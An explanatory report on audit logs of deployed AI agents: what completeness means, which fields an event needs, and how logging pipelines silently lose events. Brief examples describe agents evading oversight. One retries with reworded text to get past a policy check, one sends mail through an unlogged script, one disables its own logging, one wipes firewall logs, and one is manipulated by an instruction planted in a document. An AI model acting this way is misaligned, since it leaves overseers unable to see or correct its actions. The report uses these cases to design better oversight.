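# Audit logs of deployed AI agents, and how to know whether they are complete

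## What is an audit log of an AI agent, and what would make it complete?

An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not present can later establish who did what, when and under whose authority. Banks, hospitals and network operators have kept such logs for decades, mostly about people and ordinary programs. Logs of AI agents are newer. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools (running commands, sending messages, changing files), often with nobody watching. If an agent sends a document to the wrong person, the investigation usually starts with the log, and the log's value depends on whether anything is missing from it.

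Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a small teaching case: a firm has an agent that may read the folder on one matter, summarise it and email documents. Suppose the folder holds three documents. One run should then leave about ten events:

1. An employee gives the agent its task and the run starts.
2. The agent lists the contents of the folder.
3. It opens the three documents (three events).
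4. It saves a summary as a file.
5. The employee approves sending that file to a named recipient.
6. The agent calls the email tool with that recipient and that attachment.
7. The firm's mail system delivers the message.
8. The run ends.

The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does all of this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness passes the model a list of messages, and the model replies. If the reply contains a tool call (a structured request such as "open this file"), the harness executes it, appends the result to the list and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or a step limit is reached. The harness usually writes the log too.

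In the example, the harness would write eight of the ten events. The other two are the approval, which comes from an authorization server (a program that issues permissions), and the delivery, which comes from a mail gateway. A gateway is a component that an agent's requests must pass through to reach a model, a tool or the outside world. In Zhao's version, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the harness logged the email call at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Anything that produces events, such as these three components, is called a source. A collector receives or fetches events from the sources and passes them to a central store, where an investigator can search them together. To match entries about the same email, the investigator needs a correlation identifier, a value that those entries share (here "tx-19").

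### Audit logs and their neighbours

The same run leaves other records that look much like an audit log. Engineers use a debugging trace to find out why a step failed or took forty seconds, and keeping traces for one run in a hundred may be enough for that. Usage metrics give totals, such as the number of emails, the number of model calls, and their cost, but no details about any individual email.

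Conversation transcripts are the easiest records to mistake for an audit log. According to Pirch and colleagues, the full message list normally holds the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate reasoning, although the channel and its settings determine how much of that a user sees. A transcript can establish what the user and the model exchanged, but it is much weaker evidence of what happened outside the conversation. If the model writes "I have sent the email", that doesn't prove the email was sent. A transcript can also mislead about whether an action was authorized. In Zhao's case, one email went to a press address after somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat interface, although the authorization server held no permission that covered it.

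An operator can build an audit log from traces or transcripts, but has to add what those leave out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dashboard may hold every prompt and tool name and still lack approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against alteration. In the paper's example of why failed attempts belong in the log, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent retries with changed wording, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell that sequence from a clean run, or from one in which the agent got around the check.

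### The path of an event

Between the action and the investigator lie several steps, and events can disappear at each of them.

The first loss happens before any logging starts. An agent with command-line access can write a short script that sends mail by itself; the harness receives one command, and nothing produces an event for each message. The next loss can happen at capture, when a source turns what happened into an entry. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that on 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness that had not been modified, saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made, and nothing in those records showed a gap.

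A captured event then waits to be sent, often in memory or in a local file. It is lost if the process crashes first, or if the buffer fills up and discards it as one of the oldest entries. Events are usually lost in transit because a connection breaks, a credential expires, or the protocol doesn't confirm delivery to the sender. The collector may also reject an event that is too large, has an unexpected format, or exceeds a rate limit.

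Operators filter logs deliberately, dropping events to save money or protect privacy, and some keep only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recall that network security turned to sampling, for example one packet in a thousand, and they advise companies not to log every reasoning step and tool call of every agent. That may be sensible for monitoring, but for an audit log somebody has to record what the filter removes. Otherwise, a later reader cannot tell whether an action was filtered out or never happened.

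Finally, a log can lose events after they are recorded. In Zhao's case, an hour of the authorization server's log is lost in a storage migration, making it impossible to determine whether one of the emails had approval. Retention schedules delete events by design. People also delete them, and agents can too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

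### Completeness as a share

A log is complete if every action in a stated scope and period has an event in it. Since few logs manage that, it helps to treat completeness as a share:

completeness = (in-scope actions in the period that have an event in the log at the time of reading) ÷ (all in-scope actions in the period)

Whether a log is complete depends on the scope of the claim it is used to check. Zhao replaces the firm's loose claim that "a person approves every external email" with one about emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses between 1 and 31 March. A log could contain all of those emails but hardly any of the agent's file reads. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

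A log's completeness depends on when someone reads it, because the number of expected events it contains can change. An event may be missing at 10:03 because it is still in a buffer, appear by 10:10, and be deleted a year later under the retention schedule.

Nian and colleagues define almost the same quantity, which they call Action Coverage Rate, as the share of policy-relevant actions for which the record preserves at least one field. (The word "coverage" has a different meaning below.) An entry that reads "email tool called", with no recipient, would count, so they add a second measure, Record Fidelity, which is the average share of the necessary fields that the record preserves for the actions that do appear. A system can score 1 on the first and close to 0 on the second. For an audit, it seems better to be stricter and say that an action has an event only if the reader can tell from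 the entry which action it was.

The log shows how many events were recorded, but not how many occurred. Financial auditors face the same problem. ISA 315, an international auditing standard that Zhao borrows from, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). An auditor can test occurrence by starting from the entries and looking for the transactions behind them. To test completeness, the auditor must start from evidence outside the entries, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry.

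### Integrity, coverage and silent failure

Three other terms get confused with completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed, reordered or removed events since they were recorded. Coverage is the share of agents, action types and routes to the outside world that the operator has set up to produce events. A silent failure occurs when a source stops producing or delivering some or all of its events and nothing reports an error. The following invented situations at the firm show how the four terms differ.

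| What happens | Integrity | Coverage | Completeness | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator alters the recipient in a stored event | broken | full | full | no |
| A team starts a second agent without connecting it to the log, and the agent sends emails | intact | partial | partial | no |
| The unconnected agent sits idle all month | intact | partial | full | no |
| A harness update stops the writing of email events, and no error appears | intact | full | partial | yes |
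| The harness's disk fills up, an alarm goes off, and the harness writes nothing for an hour | intact | full | partial | no |

Integrity and completeness are the properties people confuse most easily, because both can be taken to mean that the log is all right. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every cryptographic check but records three emails, while the mail gateway's log records four.

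In 2025, the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents, silently failed to record some file accesses. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had accessed it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file, Copilot still gave the summary, but the log did not show the access. Pistachio, a security training company, found the problem by chance in July while testing a product that relied on the log. Microsoft fixed it in August and told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers.

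Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio called the log empty, whereas Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the contents of the events, which would make it a missing field. The difference matters little to someone trying to establish who opened a confidential file, but it matters for detection, because an operator who only counted events would not have noticed a missing field.

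### Why coverage often dominates

Suppose an operator has connected 95% of its agents to the log, and 99.9% of their events reach the central store. If all agents are equally active and the connected ones capture everything they do, completeness is 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9%. Out of 10,000 actions, 500 never produce an event and about 10 are lost in transit. Connecting a fifth of the missing agents would add about 100 actions to the log, while halving the losses in transit would add only about five.

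Coverage also depends on how much of the connected agents' activity produces events, and the shares multiply. If only 90% does, because nobody set up logging for, say, commands that open their own network connections, coverage falls to about 85.4%.

Equal activity is a generous assumption. If the unconnected 5% of agents carry out 20% of the actions, completeness drops to 79.9%, with the same coverage of agents and the same delivery rate. Completeness could also be higher than the equal-activity estimate, if the unconnected agents are mostly abandoned experiments. The operator can't easily tell which is true, because it has no events from those agents. It can at least count delivery losses in principle, by comparing what a source sent with what arrived.

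### What agents add to the problem

Ordinary software loses log entries too, in most of the ways described above. But a programmer who wants to log every email an ordinary program sends can search its code for the places where it sends one. An agent's model chooses its tool calls while it runs. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill (a written description of how to do a task) can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. So nobody can list in advance the events a run should log and then check the log against that list. The Copilot case is partly similar, since the wording of a request changed what the log contained.

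Agents are also taking more actions, and more of those actions have consequences. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents directly edit files, run code or execute transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. They add that the data about a single deployment is spread across several companies that do not share it.

The joint guidance of the cyber agencies describes systems that create sub-agents for parts of a task without a person asking for them. The actions of any such sub-agent may be missing from the log. Even if they are logged, the log may not show where the task originated. Nian and colleagues describe agent A delegating to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request, but not that A initiated the task.

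It can also be unclear who performed a logged action, because agents frequently act through a person's account or a shared one. In Zhao's example of the four emails, the fourth was sent from the agent's account, but a person could have used that account too. The agent's log is 75% complete for those emails if the agent sent the fourth and 100% complete if a person did, and the gateway's log alone can't show which. The cyber agencies describe a worse case, in which an attacker misuses a trusted purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log may well contain an event for every action, but every event looks legitimate because it carries the agent's identity.

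Agents differ most from a bank's payment system in who keeps the record. An investigator checking whether the harness did something it should not have, or left something out, usually has to consult a log that the harness itself wrote. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in all of them.

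## What should be recorded, and at which points?

The table below shows what a useful event would contain for the approved email in the firm's case. Most of the values come from Zhao; the recipient's address, the result and the sequence number are additions for illustration.

| Field | Example | What a reader could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | doc-agent 2.4.1 | Which software acted, and whether a fault later found in version 2.4.1 could have affected this email |
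| User or authority | user:alvarez | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Action | send_email | What kind of action it was |
| Arguments that determine the effect | to counsel@lawfirm.example; attachment hash 9f2c… | Who was meant to receive what |
| Result | accepted by the mail gateway | Whether the email left the firm or the call failed |
| Approval | permission g-5531, issued by as.example-firm.com | Whether anyone permitted this email, and where to check |
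| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Whether the permission was valid at that moment |
| Sequence number | 7 | Whether the harness wrote other events that are now missing |
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which approval and which delivery belong to this email |

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the log records the hash, an investigator can check which file the agent sent without the log having to store a copy.

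An agent's name and version number may not identify what acted, because an operator can swap the model while "doc-agent 2.4.1" stays the same. To show that a deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao wants identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and each control around the agent, such as the approval step. An agent's identifier should also never be reassigned, or old events would point to the wrong agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an Anthropic employee's proposal for platforms that host many agents per customer, requires identifiers of this kind.

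The user field matters because a valid credential doesn't show whose authority the agent used. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates five parties to a tool call: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. The organisation may have given the agent a tool that the user has no right to use, and an event that names only the agent's credential wouldn't reveal this. Pirch and colleagues describe runs that have no user because a schedule or a message from another program starts them. For a scheduled run, the field should name the schedule and whoever set it up. If the field is left empty, a reader can't tell whether the run had no user or the user wasn't recorded.

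The arguments that determine a call's effect depend on the tool. For a payment, they are the amount and the payee. For a shell command, keeping the whole command is safest, because a single character can change which files it deletes.

The approval field should point to a permission that a reader can check elsewhere, which "approved: yes" does not do. For the email to the press address, Zhao's agent log has only the confirmation click. An agent must not treat such a click as sufficient authorization, according to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The authorization server has to issue a permission for the action. An event can record both the click and the permission, but in separate fields.

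A sequence number orders the events from one source without a clock, and a jump from 6 to 8 shows that one event is missing. Timestamps can help order events from different sources, which sequence numbers can't, but the sources' clocks may disagree. If the mail gateway's clock were two seconds behind the harness's, the log could show the email arriving before the agent sent it.

### Five recording points

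An operator can record an agent's actions in at least five places. The model interface in the table is the connection the harness uses to call the model, and a tool gateway sits between the harness and its tools.

| Recording point | Visible there | Not visible there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the tool calls with their arguments, the results that go back to the model | What a script does once the harness has started it; whether a reported result is true | The team that runs the agent, and sometimes the agent itself |
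| Model interface | The messages that reach the model and the tool calls it requests | Whether the harness carried out a call; anything that happens between model calls | The model's provider, or the operator if it routes requests through its own gateway |
| Tool gateway | Calls to the tools behind it, with caller, arguments and reply | Actions that take another route; usually the user's original request | The operator, preferably through a team other than the agent's |
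| Operating system | Programs that start, files they open, network connections they make | The task behind them; the contents of encrypted connections | The machine's administrator, and the agent too if it has administrator rights |
| System acted upon | The request as it arrived, and its effect | Attempts that never reached it; which agent is behind a shared account | The system's owner, often another company |

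Suppose the document agent runs a script like the one described earlier, which sends forty emails straight to the mail server. The harness again records only one command. The model interface records that command and, if the model wrote the script, its text, so a reader could guess that forty emails were sent but not confirm that the script finished. The tool gateway records nothing because the script never called the email tool. The operating system can record that a program started and connected to the mail server. Only the mail system records the forty recipients, and it lists them under an account that people may also use.

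So the harness has the best record of the task, and the mail system has the best record of the effect. For actions with serious consequences, it seems sensible to record at both points and to block routes that bypass the tool gateway, so that the gateway's record covers everything too. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly have the user's software, the agent and the external service each record their own part. The service logs the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports. They concede that this does not help if a service refuses to record.

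Control matters as much as visibility. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar systems can modify their own code. If the logging code is part of what the agent can modify, the agent can switch off its own log. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another IETF draft, therefore recommends that a separate component write the records once an agent has an identity that an outside authority vouches for. Whenever a separate component does so, the record must name it. That is worth adding to the nine fields above, because a reader has to know who wrote an event to judge how far to trust it. (What an investigator gains by comparing records from different writers is a subject of its own.)

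### Joining events into one run

Several programs on different companies' machines may record events from a person's request to an agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz link these records with two identifiers. A trace identifier links all the records of a run, just as a correlation identifier links the records of one action. Each record also has a parent identifier, which gives the event that led to it.

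In their example, a user's request leads an agent to create a calendar entry. The agent then gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30. An investigator first collects every record with the trace identifier "trace-abc" and then places each one under its parent:

- int-001: user-123 makes a request
  - act-456: agent-42 creates a calendar entry
    - del-789: agent-42 lets agent-sub-1 send email until 10:30
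      - any email that agent-sub-1 sends would go here

If the sub-agent starts with a new trace identifier, the central store still holds every event, but the run above ends at the delegation, and the email from agent-sub-1 appears elsewhere with no apparent request behind it. An investigator may be able to match the two by time and recipient when there is little other activity, but can't if fifty sub-agents with similar tasks share one account. Losing only the parent identifier does less damage. The email is still tied to the right run, but a reader can't tell which delegation led to it.

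The consequences are worse when the agents belong to different companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Even if all three companies have complete logs, the user can't show which agent went wrong unless something links their records, and so can't tell whom to ask for a refund.

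Every participant therefore has to pass the identifiers on. The draft proposes to carry them in the headers of web requests or inside the access token, the credential that the agent presents to a service. Neither route covers every service. Replying to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026), who builds software for delegating credentials to agents, described shopping agents that visit many retail sites. Some of these sites recognise a customer only by a browser cookie, so they issue no token that could carry the identifiers, and the retailer may not know that an agent is involved. When one agent starts another through a prompt or a shell command, the identifier probably also has to pass through text that the model writes. The model may omit or alter it, so the harness should attach it instead.

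Permissions can also change during a run, so the draft gives each change its own record, linked in the same way. The draft's example records are only meant to illustrate the format, but they happen to show why this is useful. If they are read as a single run, agent-42 writes to the calendar at 10:00, and the user extends its access from reading to writing at 10:02. In a real log, an auditor would want to ask why the agent wrote to the calendar before the user extended its access, but would not see the discrepancy if the log held only the actions.

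When an identifier follows a request through many services, it links their records but also lets those services piece together what a user does. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that outside companies can learn from the identifiers roughly how large a workflow is and who took part earlier. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encryption that only a chosen auditor can undo. The auditor then needs the mapping between identifiers or the decryption key to rebuild the run, so somebody has to keep it for as long as the log.

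### What current specifications ask for

The IETF has not yet finished a standard for any of this. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after at most six months, and, as Zhao points out, a "MUST" in one creates no legal duty.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got furthest. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads (WIMSE) adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 had replaced it with a working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS is the name for the set of functions that manage an agent's identity and permissions. The last version before the replacement, from July, sets a minimum of seven items for audit events:

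1. the agent's authenticated identifier
2. the user or system it acts for, if there is one
3. the resource or tool
4. the action requested and the authorization decision
5. the time and a correlation identifier
6. any assessment of risk, or of the state of the agent's software, that influenced the decision
7. any withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

This is a list for auditing permissions. An event recorded with only the minimum fields would show that doc-agent asked to use the email tool for user:alvarez at 10:02:14 and that the server allowed it, but not who the recipient was or whether the email was sent. Zhao read the working-group version and found that it also has seven minimum fields and omits the arguments. Elsewhere, the July version says operators should be able to reconstruct a task's whole chain of actions, which would take more than these seven fields.

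Sharif's draft (version 01, 19 August 2026) has one author and twelve mandatory fields. Its "Standards Track" label reflects his intention, not IETF agreement. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz (version 01, 7 September 2026) is also an individual draft and is meant only to inform. According to the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, its supporters have asked for a meeting to form a working group on the subject. They describe the field names in their examples as placeholders.

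| Field | Kasselman and colleagues, minimum | Sharif, mandatory unless noted | Kühlewind and Birkholz, example records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Version | no | yes | no |
| User or authority | if present | no field | yes |
| Action | yes | yes | yes |
| Arguments | no | hash only | no |
| Result | no | yes | no |
| Approval | authorization decision | separate record | scope of permission, plus a record of each change |
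| Time | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequence number | no | link to previous record, with its hash | link to parent event |
| Correlation identifier | yes | identifier of one agent's session | trace identifier |

None of the three would produce the event at the start of this section, and all three leave the arguments unreadable or absent. Sharif does this to keep personal data out of the log, and his draft allows raw inputs and outputs only in a separate store. In his example, a payment agent transfers £500, and the six records contain the name of the payment tool and a hash of its parameters. They also contain the amount, in an optional field for estimated cost, but not the payee. Since the hash covers all the parameters together, an investigator who suspects a certain payee can't test that name alone and needs the exact original request.

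In Sharif's result field, "success" means that the action was allowed if the record was made before the action, and that the action worked if the record was made afterwards. Anyone who counts successes without checking the field for the record's timing will mix the two. The timing field is also only the writer's claim. One record in his example is labelled as made before the action, yet it states that the action took 145 milliseconds.

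His draft links each record to the previous one instead of using a counter. A broken link shows that one or more records are missing, but an auditor can tell how many only if the session's closing record survives and includes the optional total.

Many operators will start with the tracing tools they already have. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report traces, metrics and logs. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the details of model and tool calls, which makes it easier to search events from different harnesses together. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open how their audit identifiers would fit with OpenTelemetry. They say that W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing trace identifiers between services, would need extra information on identity, delegation and permissions to support audits.

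### Reasoning text

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they request a tool call, and the specifications differ on whether to keep it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, advice to customers of Amazon's cloud service, lists seven fields for a log entry, including the "decision rationale" but not the user or the arguments. Kühlewind and Birkholz would include reasoning where the model exposes it. Sharif allows only a hash of the reasoning, which can verify a copy kept elsewhere but can't explain anything by itself.

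Reasoning text can save an investigator a lot of time. Suppose the agent's reasoning just before it emailed the press address mentions a line in one of the three documents requesting that a copy be sent there. The investigator can open that document and look for the line. If it is there, the firm has probably found an attempt to manipulate its agent.

But the model generates the reasoning text in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that the text names what actually led to the tool call. The line may have had an effect even if the text doesn't mention it. A better test is to give the same model the same messages several times, with and without the line, and compare how often it sends the email. The operator can only do this if they have kept the messages and the exact model version, so these are more valuable to an investigation than the reasoning. The same caution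 applies to figures such as the "confidence" of 0.97 in Sharif's payment example, because a reader can't check how the agent arrived at it.

Reasoning text also tends to repeat what the agent has just read. AWS lists leaving personal data and credentials in reasoning traces as a common mistake, and advises operators to remove personal data before the log reaches storage. It therefore seems best to keep the reasoning in a separate field, labelled as model output and with stricter access controls than the rest of the log. The operator can then delete the reasoning early without losing the record of what the agent did.

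## How do events reach a central store, and where does each method lose them?

Events reach a central store by push, where the source sends them to a collector, or by pull, where the collector fetches them from the source. The harness would probably push its events, because the firm controls the harness's settings. If the firm rents its mail system from a cloud company, it probably has to pull the delivery events through that company's audit interface. An operator may need both methods, and they lose events in different circumstances.

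### Push and acknowledgements

A harness that pushes events typically works like this:

1. It creates an event and puts it in a queue in its own memory.
2. About once a second, it takes a batch of events from the queue and sends it to the collector.
3. The collector puts the batch in a queue of its own and returns an acknowledgement, a reply that confirms receipt.
4. The harness deletes its copy. If no acknowledgement arrives, it waits a few seconds and sends the batch again, with longer pauses after each failure.
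5. The collector sends the batch on to the central store in the same way.

Some widely used protocols don't acknowledge that a message arrived. Syslog, the traditional protocol for the logs of servers and network devices, often runs over UDP, which sends packets without checking that they arrive. *Syslog UDP Transport* (Okmianski, 2009) explains that syslog has no acknowledgements, so it has no effective way to resend what the network dropped. It advises senders that don't know the network's packet limit to keep messages to 480 bytes on IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol. An agent's event with its arguments can easily take up 2 KB, so the network has to split it into fragments, and losing one fragment loses the whole event.

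TCP resends lost packets, but it only confirms that data reached the other machine, not that the logging program there stored it. Gerhards and Lonvick (2012) note in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over TCP* that the programs they observed add no acknowledgement of their own. One Identity, which sells syslog software, warns that when a TCP connection breaks, messages the client has sent but the server hasn't yet received are lost.

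Events can also be lost when a collector acknowledges them too early. Dash0, a monitoring company, no longer recommends an older batching component of the OpenTelemetry Collector where data has to survive restarts, because the component can acknowledge events before delivering them. If it then crashes, the events are gone, since the source has already deleted its copies. For audit events, a collector should acknowledge a batch only after it has written the batch to disk or the next component has confirmed it.

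### Delivery guarantees and duplicates

Suppose the harness sends the event for the approved email, the collector stores it, and the connection breaks before the acknowledgement gets back. From the harness's side, this looks exactly as if the event had never arrived. If the harness sends it again, the store may end up with two copies; if it doesn't, the store may end up with none. Engineers distinguish three delivery guarantees:

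- **At-most-once:** the source sends each event once and never repeats it, so the event arrives once or not at all. Syslog over UDP is meant to work this way.
- **At-least-once:** the source keeps each event and resends it until it gets an acknowledgement. The event arrives one or more times, provided the source doesn't crash, run out of space or give up.
- **Effectively-once:** the source resends as above, and the receiver discards copies of events that it already has. The store ends up with one copy.

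An audit log needs effectively-once delivery. With at-least-once delivery alone, an investigator who finds two identical email events can't tell whether the agent sent the email twice or the harness sent the event twice.

To discard copies safely, the receiver needs an identifier that is unique to each event, and the fields already in the event don't reliably provide one. If the receiver used the correlation identifier, it would keep only one of the three events that share "tx-19". If it used a hash of the event's contents, it could discard a real event, such as the second of two reads of the same file within the same second. A sequence number fails if the harness restarts and begins again at 1, because the receiver would then discard the new event 7 as a copy of the old one.

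Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, describes a workable way to identify each event uniquely. Each process picks a random identifier when it starts and numbers its audit events from 1. The pair stays unique across restarts and when several copies of the same program run at once. The source has to assign this pair before it first tries to send the event, because an event resent with a new pair would look like a new event.

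Besides retries, duplicates can come from a pipeline that feeds several destinations. If the queue for one destination is full, the others may receive the same data more than once, according to Splunk's *Resiliency and queueing in Ingest Processor*.

### How long a source can survive an outage

While the collector or the store is unreachable, events pile up in a buffer. The time until the buffer is full is:

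survival time = buffer size ÷ (events per second × size of an event)

A 1 GB buffer that receives 100 events a second, each 2 KB, fills in 1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 2,000) = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Splunk Lantern's *Enabling persistent queue for metrics and traces* plans for an eight-hour outage, which would need 5.76 GB at this rate. The calculation should use the event rate in the busiest hour, not the average rate. If scheduled jobs raise the rate tenfold at night, a 1 GB buffer fills in only about eight minutes.

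Queues in memory are usually much smaller. OpenTelemetry's *Logs SDK* specifies the library that a harness can use to produce and send log events. The library's batching queue holds 2,048 events by default, about 20 seconds' worth at 100 events a second. Once the queue is full, the library drops further events. The library cancels an attempt to send after 30 seconds, so at that rate one hung attempt can overflow the queue.

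The library must also drop a batch if the export permanently fails, which can happen when the batch contains data the library can't encode. A batch can hold up to 512 events, so one malformed event might cause the loss of 511 valid ones.

The OpenTelemetry Collector has another queue. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* gives its default size as 1,000, but this counts requests rather than events, and a request is one batch as it arrived. How long the queue lasts therefore depends on how the source groups its events:

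| How the source sends | Events per request | Events the queue can hold | Time until full at 100 events a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each event immediately | 1 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| One batch a second | 100 | 100,000 | about 17 minutes |

Other distributions of the same software have different defaults. Bindplane, for example, sets the queue to 5,000 batches. An operator should check the value for the version they are running.

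The collector can lose events well before its queue is full. pkg.go.dev's *exporterhelper* (2025), which documents the queue's code, describes ten workers that each take a request and retry it for up to five minutes before discarding it. If the store is down for eight minutes and one request arrives every second, the workers discard the first ten requests, or about 1,000 events, while the queue is less than half full. If the outage continues, the queue fills after about 17 minutes and the collector rejects new requests too. A half-hour outage would thus leave a gap of about a minute near its start and a much longer one towards its end.

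Keeping the queue on disk protects events if the collector crashes, but it doesn't remove these limits. The queue still holds only 1,000 requests by default, or 200 MB at 200 KB per request. To use the whole gigabyte and get the 83 minutes, the operator has to raise that limit to 5,000 requests. The operator also has to change the five-minute retry limit; setting it to zero makes the collector retry indefinitely.

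A collector can also make senders wait when its queue is full, instead of rejecting their events. Elastic, which sells a search engine that many companies use as a log store, makes this the default in its version of the collector. Events then build up at the source, where the harness's queue of 2,048 events fills in about 20 seconds. After that, the harness has to either stop the agent or drop events.

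For longer outages, OpenTelemetry suggests putting a message queue such as Kafka between two collectors. Kafka stores messages on disk and lets the receiving collector read them at its own pace. If that collector is down, messages accumulate until they reach Kafka's time or storage limit. The sending collector still needs its own buffer in case Kafka is unavailable.

Events can be lost without an outage if a process ends before sending them. Operators often run an agent in a container, an isolated environment that they delete after the task. The OpenTelemetry library sends a batch only once a second by default, so the last second of events may be deleted with the container. Those events could include the record of an email that an investigator is looking for. Before the container shuts down, the harness should call the library's ForceFlush function, which sends all waiting events, but it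 can't do this if it crashes.

Even if no events are lost, the store takes time to catch up after an outage. If a source produces 100 events a second, an 80-minute outage leaves 480,000 waiting. If the source can then send 300 a second, the backlog shrinks by 200 a second and takes 40 minutes to clear. An investigator who searches the store during those 40 minutes may wrongly conclude that an action never happened.

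### Pull and the saved position

With pull, the source keeps the events and the collector has to keep track of what it has fetched. Microsoft's Office 365 Management Activity API, which provides audit events from Microsoft's office services, is a typical case:

1. An administrator turns on the audit log and gives the collector credentials. AWS, whose own collector can read this interface, lists a general permission to read the feed and another for events about data loss prevention.
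2. The collector subscribes to each type of content. Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API reference* warns that the first content can take up to 12 hours to become available.
3. The collector regularly requests a list of new content "blobs", which are files that each hold a number of events. Alternatively, Microsoft can notify the collector when there is something to fetch.
4. The collector downloads the blobs and writes the events to the central store.
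5. It saves its position, for example the end of the time range it has just covered, and resumes from there next time.

If the collector saves its position first and crashes before storing the events, it skips them when it restarts. This is called at-most-once delivery. If it stores the events first and crashes before saving its position, it fetches them again. This is at-least-once delivery, and the duplicates can be removed using unique identifiers.

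A reinstalled collector may have no saved position, in which case it can start with the oldest events still available or only with new ones. Starting with the oldest is safer, and OpenTelemetry's example configuration for Kafka does this so that the collector processes the backlog.

Pull usually tolerates longer outages than push, because the source stores its events anyway. But an outage longer than the source's retention period loses events permanently. Microsoft's interface has let collectors go back seven days. If a collector's credential expires and nobody renews it for ten days, the first three days of events are no longer available through it. Restarting the collector doesn't recover them, and it may then report no errors.

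AWS CloudTrail, which records calls to Amazon's cloud services, combines the two methods. AWS recommends using it alongside an agent's own records. CloudTrail pushes files of events to storage that the customer owns, typically about five minutes after the calls, though Amazon doesn't guarantee that time. The customer's collector then pulls the files from that storage. Events can be lost in the push if a change to the storage permissions stops CloudTrail from writing there, or in the pull if the collector misses a file.

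### Events that arrive late

Collectors that pull events can also lose them when nothing has failed. Suppose a collector polls an audit interface every ten minutes and requests only events with timestamps later than the latest it has seen. The mail system delivers an email at 10:02, but the event doesn't appear in the interface until 10:27. If the collector has already seen an event from after 10:02, it will never request this one.

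| Time of poll | Range requested | Newest event received | Is the 10:02 event available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | after 10:00 | 10:09 | no |
| 10:20 | after 10:09 | 10:19 | no |
| 10:30 | after 10:19 | 10:29 | yes, but outside the range |

Later polls will also miss the event, because the range only moves forward. Every request succeeded, so there is no error. The mail system's own log is complete.

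The usual fix is to make the ranges overlap. If the collector always requests the last 60 minutes, the poll at 10:30 covers the time from 09:30 and picks up the missing event. The collector then fetches each event about six times and uses identifiers to discard the copies the store already has. It would still miss an event that appears more than an hour late, so it makes sense to add a less frequent pass over a longer period, such as a nightly one over the previous two days.

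Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* describes a security service that similarly reads some of Microsoft's audit feeds repeatedly, at lags of 1, 10, 20 and up to 50 minutes, with further passes that look back several hours. For one feed of security alerts, the long lag is 250 minutes. These lags suggest how long a delay a collector should allow for, but not how often events arrive that late.

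A source can avoid much of the problem by letting collectors request events according to when they became available. According to BlinkOps, which makes automation software, the Office 365 interface selects content this way. The late email event would be in a blob that became available at 10:27, and a collector resuming from 10:20 would find it. A small overlap is still sensible in case a blob is listed slightly after its stated time.

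An operator has to distinguish when an event happened from when Microsoft created the blob containing it. LevelBlue, another security company, explains that events may appear out of order because Microsoft assembles the blobs from many servers, and that the timestamps can reflect the blob's creation time. If an investigator mistakes 10:27 for the time the email was sent, and permission to send it expired at 10:15, an authorized email will look unauthorized.

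### Watermarks and "complete as of"

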